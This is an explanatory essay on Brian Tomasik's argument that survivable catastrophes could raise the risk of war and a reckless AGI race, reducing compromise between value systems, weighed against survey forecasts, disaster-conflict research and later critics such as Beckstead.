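# Brian Tomasik's "How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?"

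## The essay and the ideas it starts from

*How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) is an essay by the American researcher Brian Tomasik about the long-run effects of disasters that humanity survives. Tomasik suggests that a pandemic or a nuclear war could make further war more likely, and that war could push states into a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what human minds can do. Such a race could then reduce the chance that groups with different values share influence over the future. Tomasik wrote for readers who want above all to reduce suffering and who don't automatically count the survival of civilisation as good news. In 2013 he tentatively concluded that even they may have reason to oppose catastrophes.

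In this argument, a catastrophe is a disaster that kills people on a mass scale or badly disrupts society worldwide but leaves human survivors, so extinction is a separate case.

### Tomasik, his institute and the history of the text

Tomasik studied computer science at Swarthmore College and worked as a software engineer on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, from 2009 to 2013. In 2013 he helped to start the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), a think tank on how to reduce suffering in the long-run future. Volunteers did all of its work in 2013, and its expenses for 2014 were $28,422, according to its *Transparency* page. The staff changed the name in March 2020, partly because they had come to find the old one "confusing and grandiose" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The organisation is now a London charity concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI,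 and it still hosts the essay.

Tomasik first wrote the piece as an individual on 24 February 2013, about five months before the institute existed. He made major changes on 13 November 2013, shortly after leaving Microsoft (in October, according to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*). On 20 July 2015 he added a cautionary note withdrawing his support for most work against extinction risks, and he last updated the page on 4 December 2017. The note appears near the top, but the body below it still contains the 2013 argument.

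### The question

People who worry about global catastrophes usually worry about the deaths or about the chance that nobody survives. The second concern owes a good deal to the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because survivors could and probably would rebuild civilisation. Extinction would end science and art, and the descendants humanity might have had would never be born. This argument led many philosophers to give top priority to preventing existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential.

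Tomasik starts from the war that Parfit thought less bad, the one with survivors, and supposes that they rebuild. He sets deaths and extinction aside and asks only how a catastrophe changes the direction of the surviving society, including how cooperative and humane it is and how hard its members compete to develop technology first. He treated survival as the normal case because AGI was the only known technology that he thought highly likely to wipe out humanity. In a 2008 survey that he cites, the median estimates were a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a billion people and a 1% chance that it would cause extinction.

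Tomasik considers the degree of cooperation one of the most important ways in which a rebuilt or damaged society could differ from today's. He guesses that a future in which countries race to AGI could be worse than a slow and cautious one by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%". This range is too wide to be much of an estimate, but it shows how much of the argument rests on the idea of compromise, which he works out elsewhere.

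### Why rivals might prefer a deal

Tomasik uses "compromise" to mean an arrangement in which groups with different values share influence over the future, so that each expects to get more of what it wants than it would by fighting for total control. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, a companion essay from July 2013, gives the full account. Compromise in this sense doesn't depend on goodwill, because a group can dislike everything its rival stands for and still do better by bargaining.

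In Tomasik's main example, two movements compete to control the first AGI, and the winner will be able to enforce its values everywhere. Deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems as they are, with all the suffering they contain. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. Total victory is worth 100 to the winning side, and defeat is worth 0. If the sides are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each.

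Tomasik then imagines that the welfarists propose to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some animals of every kind for diversity, and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. He supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as outright victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

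The two 60s add up to more than 100 because each side gives up the things it values least. On a graph with the ecologists' satisfaction on one axis and the welfarists' on the other, the possible settlements form a curve that bulges outward, while the expected results of fighting lie on the straight line between the two total victories. The gap between the curve and the line is the gain from trade, which Tomasik thinks should exist whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites.

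How the parties divide the gain depends on power. A group with probability *p* of winning can expect 100*p* from a fight, so it will refuse any offer below that. Tomasik works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He assumes a curve on which the ecologists' score equals 100 minus one hundredth of the square of the welfarists' score. He then applies a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The result is roughly 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. The welfarists get much less than the ecologists, but about 14 points more than they could expect from a fight. Tomasik concedes that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it. Suffering reducers are a small movement, so their position is probably closer to that of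 the welfarists in this second case than to the even match.

Tomasik also describes cases where there is nothing to gain from compromise. If someone thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter would yield only a quarter of the total value, so this person would rather gamble on a 50% chance of everything than accept a guaranteed half. Two risk-neutral groups with wholly exclusive aims also gain nothing, because a guaranteed two-thirds share is worth exactly as much to the stronger group as a two-thirds chance of everything. He expects agents of the first kind to be rare. Most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. For example, someone who wants one immortal copy of herself has little use for a second galaxy, and would happily trade a small chance of owning the cosmos for near-certainty of getting her copy.

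Deals that would benefit everyone often don't happen. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two perfectly informed states should always prefer a negotiated split to a war. Wars can still happen because the sides disagree about who would win, have reason to bluff, or can't enforce an agreement. Peaceful societies use contracts and courts to enforce agreements, but a group that has won a race for AGI has no opposition left to hold it to a promise. Tomasik compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma played once, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. In most of life, people expect to meet again, which gives them a reason to cooperate. A race for control of the future would happen only once, though Tomasik adds that the steps leading up to it give the parties many chances to cooperate or defect.

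The example of the ecologists and the welfarists shows that a better outcome is available to both, but not that they would reach it. That depends on trust, institutions and time to negotiate, all of which a disaster would probably damage, according to the essay on catastrophes.

### Suffering, space and AI

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Many of these views also value other things. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page, for instance, describes reducing involuntary suffering as the organisation's "primary ethical focus" within a broader set of values, on the ground that happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. Negative utilitarianism, the strictest of these views, holds that one should minimise total suffering and gives no weight to creating happiness. Tomasik was originally an ordinary utilitarian.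 He recalls in the *History of this website* on his essay site that until 2006 he thought creating new happy beings was a moral priority. He then came to feel that no amount of happiness could compare with the awfulness of an experience like torture.

A negative utilitarian has reason to dread humanity's spread through space, which on most moral views is something to hope for, or at worst a distraction. The disagreement is easy to see in an example Max Daniel gave, speaking for the institute in *S-risks* (2017), of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who lets happiness offset suffering may call that a triumph, but a negative utilitarian counts only the suffering and would prefer an empty universe.

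The quarter could also come about without cruelty. In *Our Mission*, a page from the institute's earlier years, Lukas Gloor points out that people's attitudes to animals have improved greatly since the Middle Ages, yet people now harm more animals than ever before because farming has become more efficient. He imagines a similar outcome "scaled up with space-faring technology".

Writers in this field now speak of s-risks, short for suffering risks. In the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni quotes the usual definition from a 2016 paper by David Althaus and Gloor: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Such suffering would typically come from the spread of civilisation or AI into space. Tomasik's essay predates that definition and uses the phrase "astronomical suffering" for the same worry.

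Work that prevents extinction also preserves the possibility of colonising space, which puts suffering reducers in an awkward position. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a measure that only prevented extinction might seem to them to make the future larger or longer without making it better. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, written in April 2013, Tomasik admitted to "mixed feelings" about such work. He therefore needed an argument for opposing catastrophes, whereas for most people the deaths would be reason enough.

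He is thinking largely of suffering in machines. "Suffering subroutines" are computations inside an AI system that might suffer, whether or not the system as a whole does. Daniel gives the example of a powerful AI that creates "worker" subprograms and steers them with something like pain, much as pain teaches a person not to touch a hot plate. This could happen without anyone intending harm, if such programs were useful to the AI and its makers didn't notice or didn't mind.

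Whether any computation can suffer is unsettled. Daniel maintains that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle, and researchers outside the suffering-focused camp now discuss the possibility too. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that people could mistake billions or even trillions of sentient AIs for unfeeling tools. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median respondent expected the welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of a trillion humans within ten years of the first such mind. Respondents disagreed on whether that welfare would be positive on balance. These are conjectures about minds that may never exist, but they suggest that a negative utilitarian's concern about suffering software is less eccentric than it sounded in 2013.

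Compromise could also reduce the number of suffering subroutines. Suppose that many groups want to run programs that suffer because those programs are efficient. Tomasik treats the suffering like pollution. Negative utilitarians could give the other groups some of the stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, in exchange for the use of slightly less efficient programs that don't suffer. Negative utilitarians have little use for stars, and the other groups don't particularly want the suffering, so a small share could be enough. But if a single group has won a race outright, it may not need to accept the offer.

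### The argument in steps

Later writers use the term "value lock-in" for a state in which one set of values controls the future so firmly that nobody can change it. Tomasik writes instead of compromise and races, and the term fits his worry only loosely, since rival groups could also lock in a fair settlement. He is also unsure that anything would stay fixed. Gloor suggests that a superintelligent AI could preserve its goals for thousands, perhaps even millions of years. In a companion essay, Tomasik calls reliable goal preservation over billions of years "very tricky" and expects that values in distant galaxies might drift apart. Drift would make losing a race less final, but it would also weaken any bargain made at the start.

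With these ideas in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe that leaves survivors disrupts societies and makes war between them likelier.
2. War and the hostility around it make states likelier to race for AGI, spending heavily, accepting more risk and refusing to cooperate.
3. In a race, each side builds whatever AGI it can get to work first, and the winner can impose its own values, so there is less room for compromise.
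4. With less compromise, every group can expect less of what it wants. For those who want less suffering, this means weaker safeguards for powerless minds, suffering subroutines among them.
5. Even people who care only about suffering therefore have a reason to want catastrophes prevented, provided that the harm done through lost compromise outweighs any reduction in the chance that humanity colonises space.

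## The main argument: from catastrophe to war to an AI race

To support his assumption that most catastrophes would leave survivors, Tomasik uses a poll of people at a 2008 conference in Oxford.

### Catastrophe without extinction

| Cause (before 2100) | More than 1 million dead | More than 1 billion dead | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wars of every kind | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
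| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published these medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They had used an informal questionnaire to ask people at the conference for their best guesses. They advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The table is now a historical record of what a group of people interested in these risks guessed in 2008.

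The questionnaire also asked about superintelligent AI, which Tomasik left out of his table. The median estimates were 10% for a million deaths, 5% for a billion and 5% for extinction. For every other cause, respondents thought extinction less likely than a billion deaths, which fits his view that AGI is the exception.

Forecasters have since repeated the exercise more carefully. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risks for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. A forum post about the results, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, lists the superforecasters' estimates for 2100. They gave a 4% chance that by then nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction,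 which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. By these estimates, nuclear catastrophe is about 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction. The ratio was 80 to 1 for engineered pathogens and less than 6 to 1 for AI.

The experts were more pessimistic about AI, putting the chance of catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so past accuracy doesn't show which group to believe.

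The figure for pathogens matters for Tomasik's later change of mind because in his 2015 note he singled out malicious biotechnology as a risk that might kill everyone rather than merely cause mayhem. The 2008 table gives that worry some support, since its extinction estimate for engineered pandemics is a fifth of its estimate for a billion deaths, but the superforecasters' ratio of 80 to 1 gives it much less.

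Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) also surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear war. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports their estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. If the yearly risk implied by the experts' median stayed constant, the total risk by 2100 would be about 17%. That lies between the 2008 medians for a million deaths (30%) and a billion (10%), so the 2008 estimates look reasonable compared with the experts' forecast, but high compared with the superforecasters'.

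### From disaster to war

Tomasik offers little evidence for the next step. He writes that all of these risks "seem likely to increase the chance of warfare" and adds that someone should look into which ones matter most. For the wars in his table, the claim is almost true by definition, and the open question is whether one war leads to another. Tomasik thinks it usually does, and points out that the Second World War would not have happened without the First. As a counterexample, he mentions the founding of the United Nations after 1945 to prevent another such war.

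Disasters that nobody intends are harder to judge. There is no modern record of how states behave after a billion deaths, and the nearest evidence comes from studies of natural hazards such as storms and droughts. Canavan and Ide, in *Contention, cooperation, and context*, reviewed the peer-reviewed research published between 2000 and 2022. They report that 55% of the studies found that disasters raise the risk of political conflict, 23% found that they lower it, and 22% found no effect. The evidence for a higher risk was strongest for low-intensity conflict, and much depended on whether a country was already unstable, unequal or badly governed. These percentages don't measure the size of the effect, and almost all of the research concerns Africa and Asia.

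Tobias Ide, the review's second author, also studied 21 armed conflicts in Africa, Asia and the Middle East that were already under way when a major climate-related disaster struck (*Rise or Recede?*, 2023). Six escalated, seven became less intense and eight didn't change. According to Ide, fighting escalated when the disaster shifted relative power and one side could use the shift to step up its military efforts. It declined when the disaster weakened one side and the other couldn't exploit this. By that logic, a pandemic that crippled one great power and spared its rival would be more dangerous than one that hit both equally hard.

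These conflicts are mostly within states, whereas Tomasik's argument requires conflict between powerful states. Ide left wars between states out of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019) because earlier research had found that disasters were unlikely to cause them. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, come closer to supporting him. They studied pairs of rival states from 1900 to 2010 and measured the time between militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Sudden disasters shortened this time, most often where there was serious unrest at home and the states had several rivals. They attribute this to leaders who have handled a disaster badly turning aggressive abroad to distract the public.

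The two findings are compatible, since most militarised disputes never become wars. Together they support the claim that a disaster makes existing rivals more hostile but doesn't usually make them fight, which is weaker than Tomasik's claim. It could be enough for his argument, because hostility alone can keep states from cooperating on AGI. Extrapolating from a cyclone to a billion deaths is still a leap. After a catastrophe that large, governments might collapse into fighting on a scale no cyclone could cause, or they might be too weak to attack anyone.

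### The nuclear precedent

Tomasik bases the link between war and a reckless race on the history of the atomic bomb. The Second World War produced an unfinished German project and the Manhattan Project, which needed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Cold War led the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to build bombs. Tomasik traces India's programme to its conflict with China, Pakistan's to the harsh terms that followed its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel's to its wars with its neighbours.

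Tomasik lists only countries that tried to build a bomb, which is a weakness. The list is good evidence that bomb programmes tend to grow out of conflict, but his argument depends on the converse, that conflict tends to produce bomb programmes. Many countries fought wars in the same decades without starting a bomb programme.

The list also contains no case in which a disaster other than war set off the sequence. The Manhattan Project drew on an American economy that the war had left physically almost untouched, whereas a country that had just lost a large part of its population might badly want AGI but be unable to build it. Tomasik allows for this when he lists possible benefits of catastrophes, saying that a severe one could slow technology and give people more time to think about its risks. He doesn't count on this benefit, because slower growth could also leave people poorer, more hostile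 to one another and less able to think about such questions.

Tomasik compares AGI to nuclear weapons because, he says, whoever builds it first "can literally take over the world". But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to impose its values everywhere, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. If AGI gave its first owner a similarly limited advantage, losing the race would be less damaging and rivals would keep some bargaining power. A decisive advantage would make the race more dangerous than the history of nuclear weapons suggests.

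### How much worse a race would be

Tomasik's guesses for the harm of an AI race range from 10% to 1000% and are not based on a calculation. He takes the high end seriously because he thinks that, although even a cooperative future would contain suffering, there is more room for things to get much worse than much better.

Recent forecasts support the view that haste is dangerous, although they measure deaths rather than suffering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts considered worlds with slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 in the slow world and a 10% chance in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the main reason for the difference was that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. The experts also gave a roughly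 25% chance that, in the rapid world, two more of today's largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast is more directly relevant to compromise, since authoritarian governments have less need to share power with opponents. But progress can be rapid without a race, so these forecasts are at best indirect evidence about racing.

A small calculation shows how the parts of the argument fit together. All of its numbers are illustrative. Let a cautious future contain 1 unit of suffering and a race future 1 + *h* units, and let *p* be the probability of a race. Expected suffering is then (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (1 + *h*), which simplifies to 1 + *ph*. Suppose that a catastrophe raises the chance of a race from 40% to 60% and that a race future holds 50% more suffering. Expected suffering rises from 1.20 to 1.30, or by about 8%. With Tomasik's other guesses for the harm of a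 race, the same catastrophe gives very different results:

| Extra suffering in a race future | Expected suffering before | Expected suffering after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.06 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 8% |
| 100% | 1.40 | 1.60 | 14% |
| 1000% | 5.00 | 7.00 | 40% |

A 20-point rise in the chance of a race is a strong assumption. If a catastrophe affects the race only through war, the rise equals the increase in the chance of war multiplied by how much a war raises the chance of a race. A catastrophe would have to make war 40 points more likely, for example, and war would have to make a race 50 points more likely. The research on disasters hardly justifies a figure like 40 points for a pandemic. If a pandemic makes war 10 points more likely and the 50-point figure stays the same, the chance of a race rises by only 5 points, and expected suffering by about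 2%.

The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and builds AGI in either case. It leaves out any change in the survivors' values and any chance that the catastrophe prevents space colonisation.

### How much depends on what people do

None of this gives anyone a reason to act if the outcome is fixed in advance. Perhaps clever descendants would always find a deal that benefits everyone, or perhaps competition would always prevent one. Tomasik says people should therefore multiply the expected benefits of their actions by X%, the chance that avoiding an AGI arms race depends on what people do now. He puts X "definitely above 33%" and thinks a realistic figure would be higher. Multiplying by one third would cut the 8% in the example to a little under 3%.

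His reasons for a high X are partly theoretical. Good institutions can make deals possible that even very intelligent people couldn't reach without them, and people who care about compromise for its own sake will accept different terms. Many strategic situations also have several stable outcomes, and the players settle on the one each expects the others to choose, known as a Schelling point. History and culture can influence those expectations.

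Schelling, who advised the American government on nuclear strategy, is also one of Tomasik's historical examples. He proposed safeguards that, in Tomasik's view, nobody else would have thought of. The economist Roger Myerson thought there was "some chance" that Schelling had saved the world. Another example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Tomasik also cites *Confronting the Bomb*, a history of the disarmament movement that credits protesters with helping to turn Ronald Reagan from a hawk into something closer to a dove.

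The examples show that history can depend on individuals, but X is about whether it depends on things people can deliberately change. Petrov happened to be on duty. A paper from OpenAI on AI and international security, which treats the early Cold War as perhaps the closest precedent for AI, likewise attributes the outcome of that period partly to "a great degree of luck". An outcome that depends on luck could have been different, but there is little that someone who wants to influence it can do. The protesters are a better example because they set out to change policy.

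The estimates of the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed imply that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe depends heavily on policy, but that outsiders have limited power over policy. The median expert thought that six feasible policies would together halve the risk, and that one of them, a secure network for communication between leaders in a crisis, would cut it by a quarter. But the experts gave only a 15% chance that governments would set up the network, rising to 25% if someone spent $500 million on the cause. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, that ten-point increase would lower it by about an eighth of a percentage point on average.

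The calculation could also count the same doubt twice. Anyone who estimates that a catastrophe would raise the chance of a race by 20 percentage points has already assumed that the outcome isn't fixed, since otherwise the rise would be zero. The discount belongs in the calculation only if the 20 points are the effect a catastrophe would have if the outcome were open.

### The argument in 2026

Tomasik expected governments to build AGI, or at least to control it. He briefly mentioned that fierce competition between companies could be dangerous, but thought the military wouldn't let something so important to national security go ahead without restraint. In 2026, companies build the leading systems and are racing one another, though no war started the race.

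A government project remains possible. At a workshop, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy how likely it was that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. The forecasters' average estimate was 28% and the experts' was 40%, according to IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*. Participants thought a government-led consortium was the most likely form, at 14%, and gave a nationalised company only 4%. They put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if such a project succeeded.

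The weaker part of Tomasik's prediction, that governments would control AGI without building it, has held up better. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The median expert on its panel estimated a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

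Tomasik was also right to name the United States and China as rivals. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between them will intensify as part of their wider strategic competition. The two governments nevertheless held talks on AI in September and November 2026. So both this kind of rivalry and diplomacy about it can begin without a catastrophe.

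A catastrophe adds less expected suffering if an AI race is already under way. In the worked example, raising the chance of a race from 90% to 100% increases expected suffering only from 1.45 to 1.50, or by about 3%. This calculation is too simple, because it treats a race as something that either happens or doesn't. A catastrophe could also make an existing race more reckless, for instance by ending the talks between Washington and Beijing, and Tomasik could fairly answer that this is the harm he had in mind. It would then be more useful to know how much a catastrophe worsens a race than how often it starts one.

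The AI race could also cause the war. A government that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance through AGI has a motive to attack before that happens. In that case, war and racing would still occur together, as in Tomasik's nuclear examples. But preventing the war would not stop the race, while slowing the race would reduce both dangers.

Many people expect such a war to be fought over Taiwan. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues saw a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 and thought that it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Strategists surveyed in late 2025 for the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) were also increasingly concerned about Taiwan, and 40% of them foresaw another world war within ten years. Most AI forecasts assume that a conflict over Taiwan would largely be about AI, according to the LessWrong post *Taiwan war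 timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Its author thinks there is a decent chance that the war would break out before either side took AGI very seriously. War would then come before the AI race, as in Tomasik's argument. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there might slow AI development for years even as it made both sides keener to win the race.

Finally, AGI may arrive before any catastrophe, in which case no later disaster can affect the race to build it. The 2008 survey covered the whole period to 2100, much of which may therefore be irrelevant. If AGI arrives at the end of 2035, for example, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before then is a little over 2% at the nuclear experts' constant yearly rate, compared with about 17% by 2100.

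Many of the catastrophes experts now fear would come from AI itself. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave a 15% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. An AI catastrophe would more likely result from the race than cause it. Preventing one would mean working on AI competition directly, which Tomasik already thought was a better use of effort than preventing catastrophes in general.

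## What values and institutions would follow a catastrophe

If a catastrophe comes before AGI, its long-run effect depends largely on what kind of society goes on to build AGI. In Tomasik's scenarios, society might survive intact but poorer and more frightened, or it might collapse and have to rebuild. Either way, a technologically advanced dictatorship might end up in control. If humans died out, another species might one day build a civilisation.

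The argument about war and an AI race applies best to a society that is still intact. Tomasik adds that people living in hardship or fear have less energy to worry about the suffering of others, let alone computations in a future civilisation. He also thinks the growing unity of rich countries, as in the European Union, is a sign that a world government may eventually form, which could enforce the bargains he hopes for. A catastrophe might reverse that trend. Under a dictatorship, policy would depend less on what the population wants, so fewer value systems would influence the future. His examples of ruthless but effective rule include Sparta, totalitarian states and the mafia.

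### Recovery

Tomasik considers civilisation in general fairly robust. It arose independently in several parts of the world, and new empires repeatedly replaced fallen ones in Egypt and China. He is less sure about industrial civilisation, because there have never been two completely separate industrial revolutions. His best evidence that it would re-emerge is that China and Europe were both close to an industrial revolution in the early 1800s, with only limited contact. Survivors would have written records, so he finds it implausible that they would fail to relearn how industry works. But they might lack the social organisation to rebuild it, or the resources, since earlier generations would have used up the most accessible minerals and fossil fuels.

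Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects population and productivity to return to present levels "within twenty thousand years" once scattered survivors can share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did. Hanson thinks the missing resources would matter little, because past growth doesn't seem to have depended much on them. Tomasik replies that growth may still require some minimum amount. Carl Shulman, who has written about recovery from nuclear war, puts the risk of permanent failure "on the lower end", even if the war killed the overwhelming majority of humanity. Stuart Armstrong also expects recovery, because governments form readily and some technically skilled people would survive, for example in submarines.

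If recovery took around twenty thousand years, the survivors' descendants would have forgotten the original quarrels long before they could build AGI. The disaster would then not lead to an AI race by way of war, so any lasting harm would have to come from the character of the rebuilt society.

Tomasik thinks that advanced technology is more inevitable than democracy. Military conflict forces societies to improve their technology, but nothing comparable forces them to share power, and he gives present-day China as an example of a successful, advanced non-democracy. However, he also cites *Why Nations Fail*, in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that "inclusive" institutions, which involve many people in government, sustain growth through innovation. "Extractive" institutions, in which a small group exploits everyone else, can deliver growth only while a country is far behind the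 technological frontier. This would favour inclusive societies in the long run. But after a collapse, survivors would be catching up with technology already described in the old world's records, so even by this theory an extractive regime might get most of the way to AGI.

Technology may also be less inevitable than Tomasik supposes. Nick Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, asked historians about this for GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). David Christian thought some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought it had required an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which other countries would never have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. Although survivors with a library wouldn't have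 to rediscover antibiotics, Beckstead suggests that innovative science also depends on tacit knowledge that students absorb from their teachers, and a catastrophe that struck the few leading research centres could end that tradition.

### Another species

If humans went extinct for some reason other than AI, Tomasik guesses that there is about a 10% chance that another species would colonise space. There would be time for one to evolve, since insects appeared about 400 million years ago and he expects life on Earth to last about another 1,000 million years. Some whales and dolphins already have an encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, of 4 to 5, compared with 7 for humans. But he finds it hard to imagine written records underwater, and the dinosaurs lasted at least 135 million years without developing a civilisation. He also suspects that most of the "Great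 Filter", the obstacles that make spacefaring civilisations rare, lies in humanity's past, so a new species would have to overcome some of those obstacles again.

Such a civilisation might be kinder than ours if its founders resembled bonobos, and crueller if they resembled chimpanzees. Tomasik thinks it would probably be less compassionate, because humans seem to value compassion unusually highly. He doubts that this possibility dominates the calculation unless the new civilisation would be more than several times worse than ours.

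His 10% estimate implies roughly how much worse the other species' civilisation would have to be. If humans would colonise space with probability *q* after surviving, extinction and survival lead to equal expected suffering in space when the other civilisation would contain 10*q* times as much suffering as a human one. If *q* is 50%, the break-even point is five times. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) points out that people who are pessimistic about human space colonisation should usually be even more pessimistic about the alternatives, which makes human extinction look less attractive to them. This effect is smaller if alien values would produce little that humans consider either good or bad.

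In *Sending a message to the future*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) considered leaving carefully chosen messages for a successor civilisation. He roughly estimated that spending about $10 million on this could make extinctions not caused by AI about 1/300 less bad.

### The roll of the dice

Tomasik says that a nuclear winter that destroyed civilisation would be a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which a new society develops. He thinks today's world was a good roll. As evidence, he cites the long-run trends towards peace and humane treatment described in Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, including the decline of slavery and torture, the absence of direct war between great powers since 1945, and growing concern for women, minorities and animals. He admits that a new roll could turn out better, but thinks it could also turn out a lot worse. By contrast,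 he thinks the modern world would plausibly look somewhat similar, though conditions would probably be somewhat worse, if Hitler had built the atomic bomb first or the South had won the American Civil War.

This is an argument about regression to the mean. Suppose today's society is better than the average advanced society by an amount *d*, and survivors of a catastrophe keep a fraction *k* of that advantage. The expected loss is then (1 − *k*)*d*. A complete restart (*k* = 0) loses the whole advantage, while a shock that leaves schools, laws and memories in place loses much less. If today's society is only average, *d* is zero and this argument implies no expected loss from a restart.

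The relevant average includes only societies that reach AGI. Tomasik concedes that technological progress may require peaceful conditions, in which case any advanced civilisation would have them and starting again would be less dangerous. It is also debatable whether today's society is a good outcome for animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count three to four farmed land animals for every living human, and estimate that 93% of farmed animals are on factory farms. A collapse would presumably end factory farming for a time. Tomasik could answer that the values of whoever builds AGI matter more than present conduct, and that concern for animals is greater now than in most of the past. That answer is plausible, but it makes *d* much smaller than Pinker's record of violence between humans would suggest.

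### The same worry from a different ethics

Beckstead doesn't mention Tomasik in the post, but he reaches a similar view of catastrophes while hoping for the future that Tomasik fears. He wants humanity to realise its long-run potential, preferably by colonising space. Many people who share that aim concentrate on preventing extinction because they assume civilisation would recover from anything less and carry on much as before. Beckstead guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not, but he isn't confident that it would be complete. Events with hundreds of millions of deaths are also much more likely than extinction, so, leaving AI aside, he puts the total long-run risk from them "in the same rough ballpark" as the risk from extinction events.

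Beckstead compares humanity to someone who is tending a sapling, hopes it will become a great redwood, and knows little about how saplings grow. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, or went without water for 20% longer than ever before, and survived, that person couldn't be confident that it would still reach its full height. Historians likewise don't agree on what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, and humanity has almost no experience of shocks on this scale. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed at most 5% of the world's population. The Black Death may have killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid progress began.

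This ignorance is a good reason to doubt that civilisation would resume its course. Whether the change would be for the worse depends on how good the present course is. Beckstead counts permanent stagnation without space travel as a failure, but a negative utilitarian may prefer it to a civilisation that reaches its full growth. Beckstead agrees most closely with Tomasik on what Beckstead calls "irrevocable technological mistakes". He thinks misaligned superintelligence would be more likely if less thoughtful scientists developed it in a violent world, under the direction of an authoritarian regime.

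Shulman had already suggested that changes in civilisation's direction, including a loss of liberal values, might matter as much as extinction in the long run, or more. He read a draft of Beckstead's post and endorsed its main point in the comments, but added that extinction-level versions of these risks might still deserve extra attention because institutions neglect them. Beckstead replied that, in most of the cases he had examined, the less extreme versions were about as neglected. Brauner and Grosse-Holz later drew heavily on Beckstead's argument and roughly estimated that the long-term benefit of preventing catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction.

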